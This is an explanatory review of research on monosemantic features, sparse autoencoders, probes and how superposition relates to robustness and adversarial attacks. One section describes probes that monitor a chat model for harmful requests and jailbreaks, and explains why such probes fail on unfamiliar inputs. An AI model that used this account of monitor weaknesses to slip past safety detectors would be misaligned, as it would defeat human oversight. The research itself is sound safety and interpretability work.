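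However, the scores leave out most of the ReLU network. In the experiment with 25 clusters, about two-thirds of the specialized ReLU neurons have more than half of their squared activation on their own cluster. Only 15.7% of active neurons are specialized, so about 10% are known to meet both criteria. The researchers do not report M for the other active neurons, which may contribute much to the network's predictions. They found that the network still predicted well after they removed the inactive neurons and refitted the output weights, but they did not test removing the specialized ones.

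The most accurate networks were not the most monosemantic either. SwiGLU had the lowest test error in both experiments, although its M was well below that of ReGLU. With 50 clusters, ReLU had an M of 0.97 and the highest error. This comparison does not isolate the effect of monosemanticity, because the activation functions differ in other ways, and gated neurons have twice as many input weights. But it provides no evidence that higher monosemanticity by itself makes a network more accurate.

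### Why neurons specialize

Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that neurons specialize early in training in a simplified version of the problem. Their proof assumes very small initial weights, so the network's output is close to zero at first and its neurons hardly influence one another. Each neuron turns towards a direction in which its output correlates with the answer.

For the cubic curve used in the proof, a cluster's contribution to this correlation grows with the cube of the neuron's weight on that cluster's predictive direction. A neuron that divides its squared weight equally between two clusters therefore achieves, other things being equal, only 2 × 0.5^1.5, or 71%, of the correlation it could achieve with one. Any small imbalance grows until the neuron is aligned with a single cluster, and the random initial weights determine which one. With 25 clusters, about 200 neurons are enough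 for a 99% chance that every cluster has at least one neuron aligned with it.

The researchers point out that the theorem does not establish monosemanticity. The network in the proof has no biases, so a neuron aligned with one cluster still fires on half of the inputs from each of the other clusters. The theorem also predicts that every neuron specializes early in training, but most active ReLU neurons in the experiments were not specialized at the end. The experiments used several kinds of curve, finite data and biases, any of which could account for the difference.

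### The advantage over a single global representation

The claim about learning from fewer examples is based on a comparison with kernel methods, which predict the answer for a new input from the answers for similar training inputs, usually measuring similarity by distance. A Recursive Feature Machine (RFM) is a kernel method that also learns which directions in the input affect the answer and gives differences along those directions more weight when measuring distance.

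An RFM uses the same coordinate weights for every input, which is a handicap when different clusters of data depend on different coordinates. Suppose the answer depends on x₃ in one cluster and on x₄ in another, and the clusters are equally common. Averaged over all inputs, x₃ and x₄ matter equally, so the RFM gives them equal weight. It then treats two inputs in the first cluster as different if their x₄ differs, although x₄ has no effect there. With 50 clusters that each depend on a separate coordinate, 49 of the 50 coordinates the RFM gives weight to are irrelevant to any given input.

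In the experiments, the RFM was about as accurate as the neural networks when there were one or two clusters. With more clusters, its advantage over a kernel method that learns no features shrank, while the networks continued to outperform both. Given enough data, the networks performed nearly as well as separate RFMs fitted to each cluster, even though those RFMs received the true cluster of every input.

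Another experiment showed that the networks had learned the clusters. The researchers grouped inputs by which neurons of a trained ReLU network contributed to the prediction, then fitted a separate RFM to each group. These RFMs consistently outperformed a single RFM fitted to all inputs. The researchers specified the number of clusters, but not which inputs belonged to each one.

Abedsoltan and colleagues also prove that a neural network needs fewer training examples than a kernel method or an RFM when the number of clusters, K, is large. On the order of K⁷ examples are enough for the network's error to approach zero as K grows. For the other two methods, no fixed power of K is enough, even if the RFM starts with the correct weights for every direction.

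The reason is that the kernel methods in the theorem treat all predictive directions alike. If we write the curve g as a sum of polynomials of increasing degree, these methods need on the order of K^q examples to learn the part of degree q. With K³ examples, for instance, they miss everything above degree 3. The theorem covers bounded, non-constant curves, which always have parts of arbitrarily high degree, so some error remains. A network avoids the problem by using separate neurons for each cluster, so those neurons have to learn a function of only one variable.

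The theorem is little help in estimating how many examples a real network needs. With K = 50 clusters, K⁷ is about 780 billion, while the experiments used at most 500,000 examples. The theorem also concerns the network that best fits the training data within a limit on the size of its weights, and does not show that ordinary training would find that network.

More importantly, the comparison is between neural networks and kernel methods, not between monosemantic and polysemantic networks. It shows that learning separate features for each region of the input can reduce the number of examples a network needs. A polysemantic network might also learn such features, if combinations of its neurons identified the cluster. Testing whether monosemanticity matters would require training two networks of the same design, discouraging specialization in one of them, and comparing how many examples each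 needs.

The data also favours monosemantic neurons more than natural data would, because each input belongs to exactly one cluster, so the concepts never occur together. A network with 4,096 neurons has more than 80 for each of the 50 clusters, so it doesn't have the shortage of neurons that is supposed to make superposition worthwhile.

### The earlier debate about disentanglement

Researchers had debated a similar question for years under the name "disentanglement". A representation is disentangled if it stores the factors that vary in the data, such as an object's shape, colour and size, in separate units. This requires that each unit reflect only one factor (modularity) and that each factor occupy only one or a few units (compactness). Modularity is close to monosemanticity, although a unit for size usually varies continuously instead of switching on for one particular size.

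Most of this work used variational autoencoders (VAEs), networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from that list. Researchers added training penalties that encourage the numbers to vary independently. Many expected disentangled representations to make later tasks learnable from fewer examples, because a classifier could use the relevant factor directly.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, found no reliable evidence that specialized neurons help a network learn from few examples. They trained more than 10,000 models with six methods on seven datasets, then trained simple classifiers to recover the underlying factors from each representation. They measured efficiency as accuracy with 100 labelled examples divided by accuracy with 10,000. More disentangled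 representations did not reliably score higher.

This ratio can be misleading. A representation that gives 60% accuracy with 100 examples and 90% with 10,000 scores 0.67, while one that gives 45% and 60% scores 0.75, although it is less accurate at both sizes. Locatello and colleagues also warn that their methods did not reliably produce disentangled representations, so better methods might give a different result. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), concludes more cautiously that greater disentanglement does not seem to "necessarily" reduce the number of examples needed.

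*Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2019) reports a more favourable result on a harder task, a visual puzzle like those in intelligence tests. A network is given a three-by-three grid of pictures with one missing and has to choose the missing picture from six options by working out which factors stay constant along each row. The researchers trained 360 VAEs on single pictures, then used the VAEs' representations to train 3,600 networks on the puzzles.

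Up to about 20,000 training steps, networks with more disentangled representations tended to solve more puzzles. By 100,000 steps the correlation was no longer strong, and how accurately the VAE rebuilt its pictures had become a better predictor of success. "Few" examples is again relative, since 20,000 steps with 32 new puzzles each add up to 640,000 puzzles. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) describes a repeat of the experiment with VAEs that received some information about the factors during training. The benefit again appeared only when the reasoning network had seen relatively few puzzles.

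In the 2019 study, the disentanglement scores that best predicted early success mostly measure modularity (whether each unit reflects only one factor). Scores that focus on compactness (whether each factor has its own unit) predicted it less well, which suggests that modularity matters more. The networks never saw the same set of puzzles twice, so preventing overfitting to a fixed training set cannot explain the early advantage, though it might explain the fine-tuning results on ImageNet-100. But the study compares existing VAEs, which may differ in other ways that affect learning.

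### New combinations of familiar concepts

Disentanglement should also help with compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar concepts. If a network has one unit for colour and another for shape, and has learned from red squares, red circles and blue squares, a blue circle is just a new pair of familiar values.

The evidence has mostly gone against this expectation. *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) summarizes two studies that tested VAEs on combinations left out of training. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) chose these combinations by hand, while Xu and colleagues chose them at random in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning* (2022). In both studies, disentanglement was either unrelated to success on the new combinations or associated with worse results.

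A small example shows why perfect units may not be enough. Let u be 1 for blue and 0 for red, let v be 1 for a circle and 0 for a square, and let the later layers compute

f = au + bv + cuv

where a, b and c are learned weights. The product uv is zero for red squares, red circles and blue squares, so training on these gives no information about c. The output for a blue circle is a + b + c, which could be anything, even though both units are perfectly monosemantic. If the later layers can only add up the contributions of the units, as a linear probe does, c is zero and the network can generalize. But it will then be wrong whenever the two factors really do interact.

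Later work also traced the problem to interactions between factors. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Montero and colleagues in which highly disentangled models still failed on new combinations when factors interacted. The paper concludes that the relationship between disentanglement and compositional generalization remains unclear.

*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) also calls the question open. It notes that Montero and colleagues studied only some kinds of network, and that other researchers have found benefits in specific settings. It also cites evidence that networks with compositional representations can fail because they memorize training examples or rely on shortcuts, which are patterns that happen to work on the training data.

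The newer experiments on monosemanticity do not address this problem. In the few-shot test on ImageNet-100, the validation images come from the same 100 classes as the training images. Abedsoltan and colleagues also test their networks on new inputs from the same clusters. Researchers could test the problem more directly by training monosemantic and polysemantic networks on images without certain pairs of concepts, then measuring their accuracy on those pairs.

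## Do the gains hold when the inputs change?

In the experiments so far, the test inputs came from the same source as the training inputs. A classifier in use may instead receive noisy images, drawings or photographs taken in fog. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of such changes on ImageNet-100, using the three sets of features from their label-noise experiment. They trained each linear probe on unaltered images with correct labels, then tested it on sketches, photographs repainted in the style of artworks, images with added random noise, and photographs with common corruptions such as blur.

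| Test images | Ordinary | SAE | NCL | Share of the loss that NCL recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 66.8 | 66.1 | 66.8 | |
| Gaussian noise, strength 0.2 | 58.8 | 59.0 | 61.4 | 33% |
| Gaussian noise, strength 0.4 | 42.9 | 43.4 | 46.5 | 15% |
| Gaussian noise, strength 0.6 | 28.9 | 30.7 | 33.3 | 12% |
| Uniform noise, strength 0.6 | 60.7 | 61.1 | 61.9 | 20% |
| Sketches | 23.5 | 24.4 | 25.2 | 4% |
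| Stylized | 16.5 | 17.2 | 18.7 | 4% |
| Corruptions | 31.7 | 32.5 | 33.6 | 5% |

The last column gives NCL's lead as a percentage of the accuracy that ordinary features lose. With the strongest Gaussian noise, for example, ordinary features lose 37.9 points and NCL leads by 4.4, which is 12% of the loss.

NCL outperformed ordinary features on every kind of altered image, but by much less than under label noise. With 90% wrong labels, NCL gained 13.6 points and the SAE 11.2. On sketches, stylized images and corruptions, NCL gained about two points and the SAE less than one. NCL recovered between 42% and 63% of the accuracy that ordinary features lost to wrong labels on this dataset, but about 5% of what they lost on the three more realistic kinds of shift.

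This is probably because wrong labels and changed inputs affect different parts of the system. Wrong labels distort the classifier but not the features, so features that are harder to overfit can help a great deal. When the inputs change, the features themselves are altered, even though the classifier is intact. If the network does not recognize a boathouse in a sketch, its boathouse unit does not activate, however monosemantic it is. An SAE can do little about this because it computes its latents from the same ordinary features.

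Zhang and colleagues report no margins of error for these results. With 5,000 test images, the usual number for 100 ImageNet classes, an accuracy of 25% has a standard error of about 0.6 points. The comparison is somewhat more precise because all three probes are tested on the same images, but the SAE's gains of 0.7 to 0.9 points are still small. NCL's lead is more consistent, but it depends on comparing separately pretrained networks, which can differ by chance.

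In the toy task with 40 concepts, monosemantic features had an accuracy of 0.19 and polysemantic ones 0.16 when Gaussian noise was added to the test inputs. Zhang and colleagues also state that input noise affects their separability measure, J, much as label noise does. A short calculation (not in the paper) shows that the earlier objection to J applies here too. If x₁ and x₂ each receive independent noise with a large variance s², the noise in x₁ − x₂ has variance 2s². J then approaches 0.41/s² for x₁ and 0.37/s² for x₁ − x₂, so the monosemantic feature scores higher. On the scale-independent version of J, the polysemantic feature scores higher, with a value approaching 0.53/s, compared with 0.41/s for the monosemantic one.

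### Corrupted images and class selectivity

An older experiment suggests the opposite. In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested how their training penalty on class selectivity affects robustness, using Tiny ImageNet images with 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. ResNet18 classified 13.5% of the corrupted images correctly without the penalty and 17% with a penalty of α = −2.

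The improvement appeared for all 15 types of corruption in ResNet18, 14 of 15 in the larger ResNet50, and 14 of 19 in ResNet20, which was trained on CIFAR-10. Rewarding selectivity either made no difference or lowered accuracy on corrupted images. The penalty also raised ResNet18's accuracy on clean images, which could account for part of the gain, but Leavitt and Morcos found similar results after controlling for clean accuracy. They did 20 training runs for each setting of ResNet18 and ResNet20 and five for ResNet50, so this evidence is better replicated than the comparison between NCL and ordinary features.

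AugMix, a training method that mixes several altered copies of each image, makes networks more robust to corruptions. It also lowered class selectivity, by about as much as a weak penalty on selectivity did.

One possible explanation is that spreading information over many units dilutes random disturbances. If four units represent the same value, each with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 0.5, the noise in their average has a standard deviation of 0.25. Averaging does not help if an attacker can push all four units in the same direction. Leavitt and Morcos did find the opposite pattern for adversarial attacks, with more selective networks holding up better. Selectivity made no clear difference on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong.

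To see how disturbances spread, they counted the independent directions needed to describe 95% of the variation in each layer's activations, then did the same for the changes that a corruption or an attack produces in those activations. Both counts were higher in the early layers of networks with low selectivity. Although these networks coped better with corruptions, their individual units were more sensitive to small input changes on average. That sensitivity varied less from image to image.

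These results conflict with those for NCL only if class selectivity and semantic consistency measure the same property in the same layers. The penalty acts on every convolutional layer, whereas NCL constrains a single set of features after the last one. The penalty also hardly changed how selective combinations of units could be in the last two convolutional layers. A network might therefore do best with early units that many classes share and late units that each respond to one class. No study discussed here tested that combination, and Leavitt and Morcos warn that their findings may not extend beyond convolutional networks trained to classify images.

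### Using a sparse autoencoder to protect CLIP

CLIP is a network trained to match images with their captions, so it can classify an image without further training by comparing it with short descriptions, such as "a photo of a boathouse". Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet makes it more accurate on ImageNet photographs but often less accurate on other kinds of image. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called SAE-FT that aims to prevent this loss.

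They first train an SAE on the representations of the original CLIP, with 2,048 latents of which 16 are active for any image. During fine-tuning they keep the SAE fixed and compare each image's representation before and after the change. Let r⁰ and r be the two representations, s⁰ and s the SAE's latents for them, and W the SAE's decoder. The training objective gains two penalties:

‖(r − r⁰) − W(s − s⁰)‖² and the sum of |sₖ| over all latents k that were inactive in s⁰

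The first penalty keeps the change in the representation within what the SAE can express. The second discourages the network from activating latents that it did not previously use for that image. Suppose a photograph originally activates the "schooner" latent at 0.8 and the "pirate ship" latent at 0.5. Swapping the two values does not increase the second penalty, but turning on a new latent, such as "lighthouse", does. In one of the paper's examples, a swap like this corrected the original CLIP's misclassification of a pirate ship as a schooner.

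Morelli and colleagues compared the method with simpler penalties that need no SAE. The L1 and L2 penalties limit the size of r − r⁰ directly. The PCA penalty discourages changes outside the 16 directions in which the original representations vary most. WiSE-FT instead averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned networks. The last column averages accuracy over four shifted test sets: artistic renditions, hard photographs, sketches and a newly collected version of ImageNet.

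| Method | ImageNet | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 68.3 | 59.5 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 81.3 | 59.1 |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7 | 64.4 |
| L1 penalty | 82.8 | 64.3 |
| L2 penalty | 82.8 | 64.5 |
| PCA penalty | 82.6 | 64.5 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 64.6 |

SAE-FT improves on standard fine-tuning by 5.5 points on shifted images, but the L2 penalty, which does not use concepts, improves on it by 5.4. The 0.1-point difference equals the standard deviation across SAE-FT's three training runs. Morelli and colleagues call the gain over direct penalties "marginal" and present interpretability as the method's main advantage.

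They also tested the ImageNet-tuned networks on four other image collections, using CLIP's text descriptions of the new classes. SAE-FT and the L2 penalty both averaged 87.8%, compared with 83.1% for standard fine-tuning. On satellite images, measured by accuracy in the worst-performing group, both scored 42.8%.

SAE-FT did better on iWildCam, a set of wildlife camera photographs. Its F1 score (which counts both missed and mistaken identifications) on the shifted test set was 38.1, against 34.7 for the L2 penalty and 35.6 for standard fine-tuning. The original CLIP scored only 11.0, so the network has to change a lot, and Morelli and colleagues argue that SAE-FT allows more useful change than a penalty that treats all directions alike. The standard deviation across runs was 1.6, so the advantage is plausible but not firmly established.

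Even this advantage would not show that monosemantic units are robust, because the SAE is used only to compute the penalties. The finished network classifies with CLIP's own units, which have not been made monosemantic.

Keeping more of the original latents also seems to matter little. On average, the latents active before and after fine-tuning overlapped by 43% with WiSE-FT, 67% with the L2 penalty and 78% with SAE-FT, yet the three methods differ by only 0.2 points on shifted images. The SAE's design made a bigger difference. Doubling the number of latents lowered the average by about two points, and doubling the number active at a time lowered it by about four. Morelli and colleagues did not readjust the strength of the penalties for each SAE, which may explain some of the drop. Still, both drops are much larger than the 0.1-point advantage over the L2 penalty.

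### Probes on language models

Kantamneni and colleagues ran a much broader test on text. They collected 113 two-way classification tasks, such as telling whether a headline appeared on a front page and whether one sentence follows from another. For each text, they recorded activations from one layer of the open language model Gemma-2-9B at the last token (a word or piece of a word). They trained some probes on these activations and others on an SAE's latents.

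The SAE probes used logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The probes on the original activations used either logistic regression or one of four other methods, including nearest neighbours and small neural networks. Each probe was scored by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

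With 113 tasks and many SAEs, some SAE probes will beat the baselines by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose the best method for each task on validation data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without, and compared the chosen methods on separate test data. With up to 1,024 training examples, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes made the average test score slightly worse.

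They had expected SAEs to help under harder conditions, where a small set of meaningful latents should overfit less. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Access to SAE probes did not meaningfully raise the average score in either case.

To test the effect of wrong labels, they flipped between 0% and 50% of the training labels. With two classes, labels carry no information at 50%. Validation labels were wrong too, which would have made validation scores unreliable for choosing a method, so they compared logistic regression on the activations with a single SAE probe that used 128 latents. The SAE probe did no better on average at any noise level.

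This contrasts with the gains on ImageNet-100. The experiments differ in many ways, including the type of data, the number of classes and the use of only some latents in the SAE probes. The baseline may be especially important, because Kantamneni and colleagues gave it a penalty on large weights and tuned the penalty's strength. As suggested earlier for the image features, such a penalty may leave less for monosemantic units to improve.

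One task did provide a more favourable example. CoLA is a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, and it contains labelling errors that nobody introduced on purpose. The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority of the models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the sentences with disputed labels, a single SAE latent that responds to ungrammatical text agreed with the majority most often, followed by an SAE probe with 128 latents, with logistic regression considerably behind both. But the three were about equally accurate over all sentences, so the single latent must have done worse on those with undisputed labels.

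### Single-concept latents that fail to transfer

Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on ordinary data for eight tasks, then tested them on 300 changed examples per task. For three tasks, they translated the texts into other languages. For three more, they altered the spelling of names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. For the last two, they used an existing set of harder versions of grammar and inference tasks. SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on the model's activations.

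A unit can be monosemantic and still not be robust. A single SAE latent, described as responding to mentions of living rooms, detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but on French sentences its AUC fell to 0.64. When the researchers gave the model translations of the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English phrase and did not respond to the French one at all. The latent may well have one meaning, but that meaning is closer to the English words "living room" than to the room itself.

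The researchers also considered whether some of the latents in a probe pick up accidental features of the training data. They had a language model rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, and removed the least relevant ones. Keeping only the top latent raised the AUC on changed inputs by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for the inference task. These gains were much smaller than the drop caused by changing the inputs, so irrelevant latents were not the main problem.

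A monosemantic latent can also track an accidental feature of the data. In a task that asked whether a person or ChatGPT had written a text, one latent scored 0.82 although it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts in that dataset were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. A probe based on this latent would fail if someone made the endings uniform. The latent's clear meaning made the flaw easy to find, but Kantamneni and colleagues later found it with an ordinary logistic regression probe too, by checking which words in a large body of text activated that probe most.

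Other comparisons on text have given mixed results. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) compares probes on SAE features with probes on the model's own activations. The probes detect whether the model treats a question as answerable, and were trained on one dataset and tested on four others. Probes on the model's own activations did better within a dataset, but across datasets both kinds varied widely and neither was consistently ahead. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Bricken and colleagues, who trained probes to detect text about biological weapons. In that study, SAE features transferred well to other languages in some settings, perhaps because the task depends largely on vocabulary.

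Bricken and colleagues had also reported a slight overall advantage for SAE probes. They took each latent's highest value across the whole text instead of its value at the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 tasks, and the share on which SAE probes beat the baseline rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then let the baseline combine information from the whole text too, by learning how much weight to put on each token, and the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%.

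The researchers' own conclusions changed in the same way. Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels first published a more optimistic post, *SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!* They later added a correction that calls the results "substantially more negative" after comparison with stronger baselines.

### Detecting harmful requests

In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a similar experiment on a single safety task, detecting harmful user requests to a chat model. They expected a probe that used only a few SAE latents to ignore accidental patterns and so work better on unfamiliar requests.

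The probes were trained on 4,046 requests, with harmful ones from the HarmBench collection and harmless ones from the Alpaca collection. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to make a model ignore its safety training. Some harmless requests contained harmful text but asked only for something innocuous, such as a word count. The out-of-distribution test used another 3,850 requests from different collections. Its jailbreaks and innocuous instructions, such as repeating a text in capital letters, were not in the training data.

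A linear probe on the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B achieved an AUC of 0.999 on requests unlike those in training. A probe based on a single SAE latent did much worse and could not fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 latents were almost perfect on requests like those in training but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had predicted. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

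To measure how much the SAE's imperfect reconstruction contributed, they also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations and compared it with a probe on the originals. Using the reconstructed activations lowered the score by 0.0018 on familiar requests and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. With the SAE trained further on chat data, the drops were 0.0024 and 0.039. Reconstruction errors therefore seem to matter much more when the inputs change, and a test on familiar data would hardly reveal the problem.

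One detail of the experiment favours the linear probe. By inspecting SAE latents, the researchers had noticed accidental differences between the two training collections, such as questions appearing only in the harmless requests. They removed such differences before training the final probes, so the linear probe could not rely on them.

Smith and colleagues offer several explanations. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, the SAE may not have learned the relevant concepts cleanly, or accidental patterns may have latents as clear as those for the real signal. The last possibility is a problem for the general argument that monosemantic units are robust. A probe that selects a few latents by how well they predict the training labels will not favor the right concept over an accidental pattern if both have a latent and both predict the labels equally well.

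### Replies from defenders of SAEs

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that these experiments test whether a classifier generalizes better when it depends on a small set of sensible concepts, not whether SAEs find a model's concepts. He argued that even if an SAE decomposed a model's activations perfectly, probes that use a few latents might not generalize much better than ordinary ones. One of the DeepMind researchers answered that people care about detecting harmful intent, so it still counts against SAEs if linear probes succeed at it and SAEs do not.

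Marks defends SAEs as a tool for understanding models, but his objection makes the negative results more relevant to claims about robustness. The hypothesis he describes is close to the claim that monosemantic features generalize better because each has one meaning. Even before the experiments, he considered the arguments for the hypothesis fairly weak.

Another participant in the same discussion called the comparison unfair to SAEs. An SAE loses some of the information in the activations, and a probe with a few latents can use only part of what remains, whereas a linear probe can look for the direction that best fits the labeled concept. The model's own concept may also differ slightly from the one people used to label the data. A contributor to *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about the results of Kantamneni and colleagues, argued that the results matter little to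 anyone who wants SAEs only for discovering unexpected features, but make SAEs look less useful for other practical tasks.

Marks proposed what he considers a fairer test, in which a person reads the descriptions of the latents and decides which ones a classifier may use. He and his colleagues had done this for a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies and had come to rely on gender. They removed latents related to gender, without needing labelled examples that separated gender from profession. Other researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well. Marks accepts that the task was therefore easier than he had thought, and he is now less confident that the method would work on a more complicated one.

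## Does less superposition make a network harder to attack?

Unlike the noise, blur and fog in the previous experiments, an adversarial perturbation is computed to make a particular network fail. It is too small to change how a person would label the input. Some researchers attribute the success of such attacks to superposition, and they have shown in toy models that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable. The evidence from image classifiers is much weaker, and it concerns overlap between concepts more than whether single units are monosemantic.

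For an input x, the attacker looks for a change δ, no larger than some limit ε, that makes the network answer x + δ incorrectly. The limit can apply to each pixel separately or to the length of δ (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then brings δ back within the limit.

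### How interference helps an attacker

Suppose the direction of a target concept has a dot product of 0.2 with each of the directions of 50 other concepts. Raising each of the 50 by 0.1 moves the target's readout by 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.0, as if the target had appeared at full strength. If all the directions were orthogonal, these changes would not affect the readout. The attacker could move it only by changing the target itself, and a change of 0.1 would move it by 0.1.

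Ordinary inputs rarely have this effect, because few of the 50 concepts are present at once. Random changes mostly cancel out. If each of the 50 concepts goes up or down by 0.1 at random, the readout typically moves by only 0.14.

How much superposition helps the attacker depends on how the attack is limited. If each concept can change by at most 0.1, superposition raises the largest possible movement of the readout from 0.1 to 1.1. If the limit is on the total length of the change, the gain is smaller. Changing 50 concepts by 0.1 each has a length of 0.71, and a change of that length to the target alone would move the readout by 0.71 even without superposition. The best attack changes each of the other concepts a fifth as much as the target. It moves the readout by 1.73 times its own length, compared with 1 times when the directions are orthogonal.

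### Evidence from toy models

The idea comes from Elhage and colleagues. In their toy networks without superposition, the output for the first concept depends on the inputs with weights (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, the weights are more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where ε is a small overlap, not the attacker's limit. They tested attacks whose length was 10% of an average input's. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely tracked the number of concepts per dimension.

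A short calculation, not in the paper, suggests why. Let the columns of W be n concept directions of length 1, spread evenly over m dimensions, so that WWᵀ = (n/m)I. The weights for concept i are row i of WᵀW, and the squared length of that row is

(WᵀWWᵀW)ᵢᵢ = (n/m)(WᵀW)ᵢᵢ = n/m

The best attack of a given length points along these weights, so the squared change in the readout is proportional to n/m, the number of concepts per dimension. In the earlier triangle of three concepts in two dimensions, the weights for concept 1 are (1, −0.5, −0.5), with a squared length of 1.5. This calculation ignores the ReLU, which blocks some of these changes.

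Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended the experiment to 100 concepts and 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks on data in which concepts appeared with different frequencies, and attacked them with a single gradient step after adding a little noise. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except that it dropped when the networks arranged concepts in opposite pairs, two to a dimension. The amount of superposition therefore does not fully determine a network's vulnerability.

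In this experiment, the networks with more superposition also received sparser inputs. Gorton and Lewis argue that sparser inputs should make attacks harder, because fewer outputs are active and able to pass gradients back to the attacker. If so, the experiment underestimates the effect of superposition.

### Predicting an attack from the geometry

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a classification task instead. Each input has one group of numbers per class, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest sum. A linear network compresses the input into m dimensions and computes a score for each of k classes. Because the researchers know the rule, they can check whether a perturbation has changed the true class. They count an attack as successful only if the true class is unchanged.

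Let W_e be the matrix that compresses the input, and w_s and w_t the directions along which the network reads the scores of the original class and the attacker's target class. A change δ raises the target's score relative to the original's by (w_t − w_s)ᵀW_eδ. For a fixed length of δ, this is largest when

δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

An example from the paper shows how an attack can involve an unrelated class. Suppose each class has a single input, and the directions for classes 1 and 2 are (1, 0) and (0, 1). To turn class 1 into class 2, the attacker moves the representation along (−1, 1). If class 3 has the direction (0.71, 0.71), its dot product with this movement is zero, so the best attack does not change class 3's input. If class 3 instead has the direction (0.71, −0.71), the best attack changes the inputs for classes 1, 2 and 3 in the proportions −1, 1 and −1.41, so the evidence for class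 3 changes the most.

PGD found attacks that closely matched this formula. Their average cosine similarity with the predicted attack was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with 0.00 for random directions. But PGD follows the gradient, which in a linear network is W_eᵀ multiplied by a combination of the class directions. When one rival class dominates, that combination is close to w_t − w_s. PGD should therefore match the formula even when the directions are orthogonal, so the match confirms the formula but doesn't show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

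Experiments that vary the amount of superposition give better evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of the 1,000 attacks tried at each strength succeeded. The table gives accuracy under attack, in percent, for networks with more classes per dimension.

| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 2 dimensions | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
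| Network with 5 dimensions | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

The number of classes also increases along each row, which might make the task more fragile for other reasons. Comparing the two rows helps to rule this out, because the network with ten classes in five dimensions is right 87.2% of the time, while the one with eight classes in two dimensions is right only 11.1% of the time. The wider network also has more capacity, however, and usually does better at a given number of classes per dimension.

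### Why attacks transfer between networks

An attack computed for one network often works on another trained separately. This may be because the formula for the best attack depends only on dot products between directions, so two networks whose directions differ only by a rotation have the same best attacks.

Stevinson and colleagues tested this with seven classes in two dimensions. When the inputs for different classes were independent, each training run arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the classes came in pairs that tended to be active together, 33% transferred. When all the classes were linked in a ring, with neighbours tending to be active together, nearly every run learned the same arrangement and 98% transferred.

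For image classifiers, they report that separate training runs produce similar patterns of interference, which this kind of transfer requires. The explanation may not apply to networks that start from one pretrained on millions of images. In their experiments, these networks reached close to 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the arrangement of classes differed at random between runs. If shared interference were the main reason for transfer, attacks should rarely transfer between these networks.

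### Image classifiers

To vary superposition in a real classifier, Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer just before the output of a vision transformer (an image network built from the same components as a language model). They trained the network on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes. The attacks could change each of a pixel's colour values by at most 2 steps out of 255.

| Dimensions in the narrow layer | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
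|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between class directions | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Correlation between predicted and actual side effects | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy on clean images, % | 57.6 | 78.2 | 87.5 | 89.1 |
| Accuracy on corrupted images, % | 50.2 | 66.5 | 74.8 | 77.2 |
| Accuracy on attacked images, % | 11.5 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 13.8 |

The "side effects" are the changes an attack causes in the scores of classes other than the original and the target. For example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". When the layer had two dimensions, overlaps between the class directions predicted these effects well. The trend was the same on three other image datasets and in two other kinds of network.

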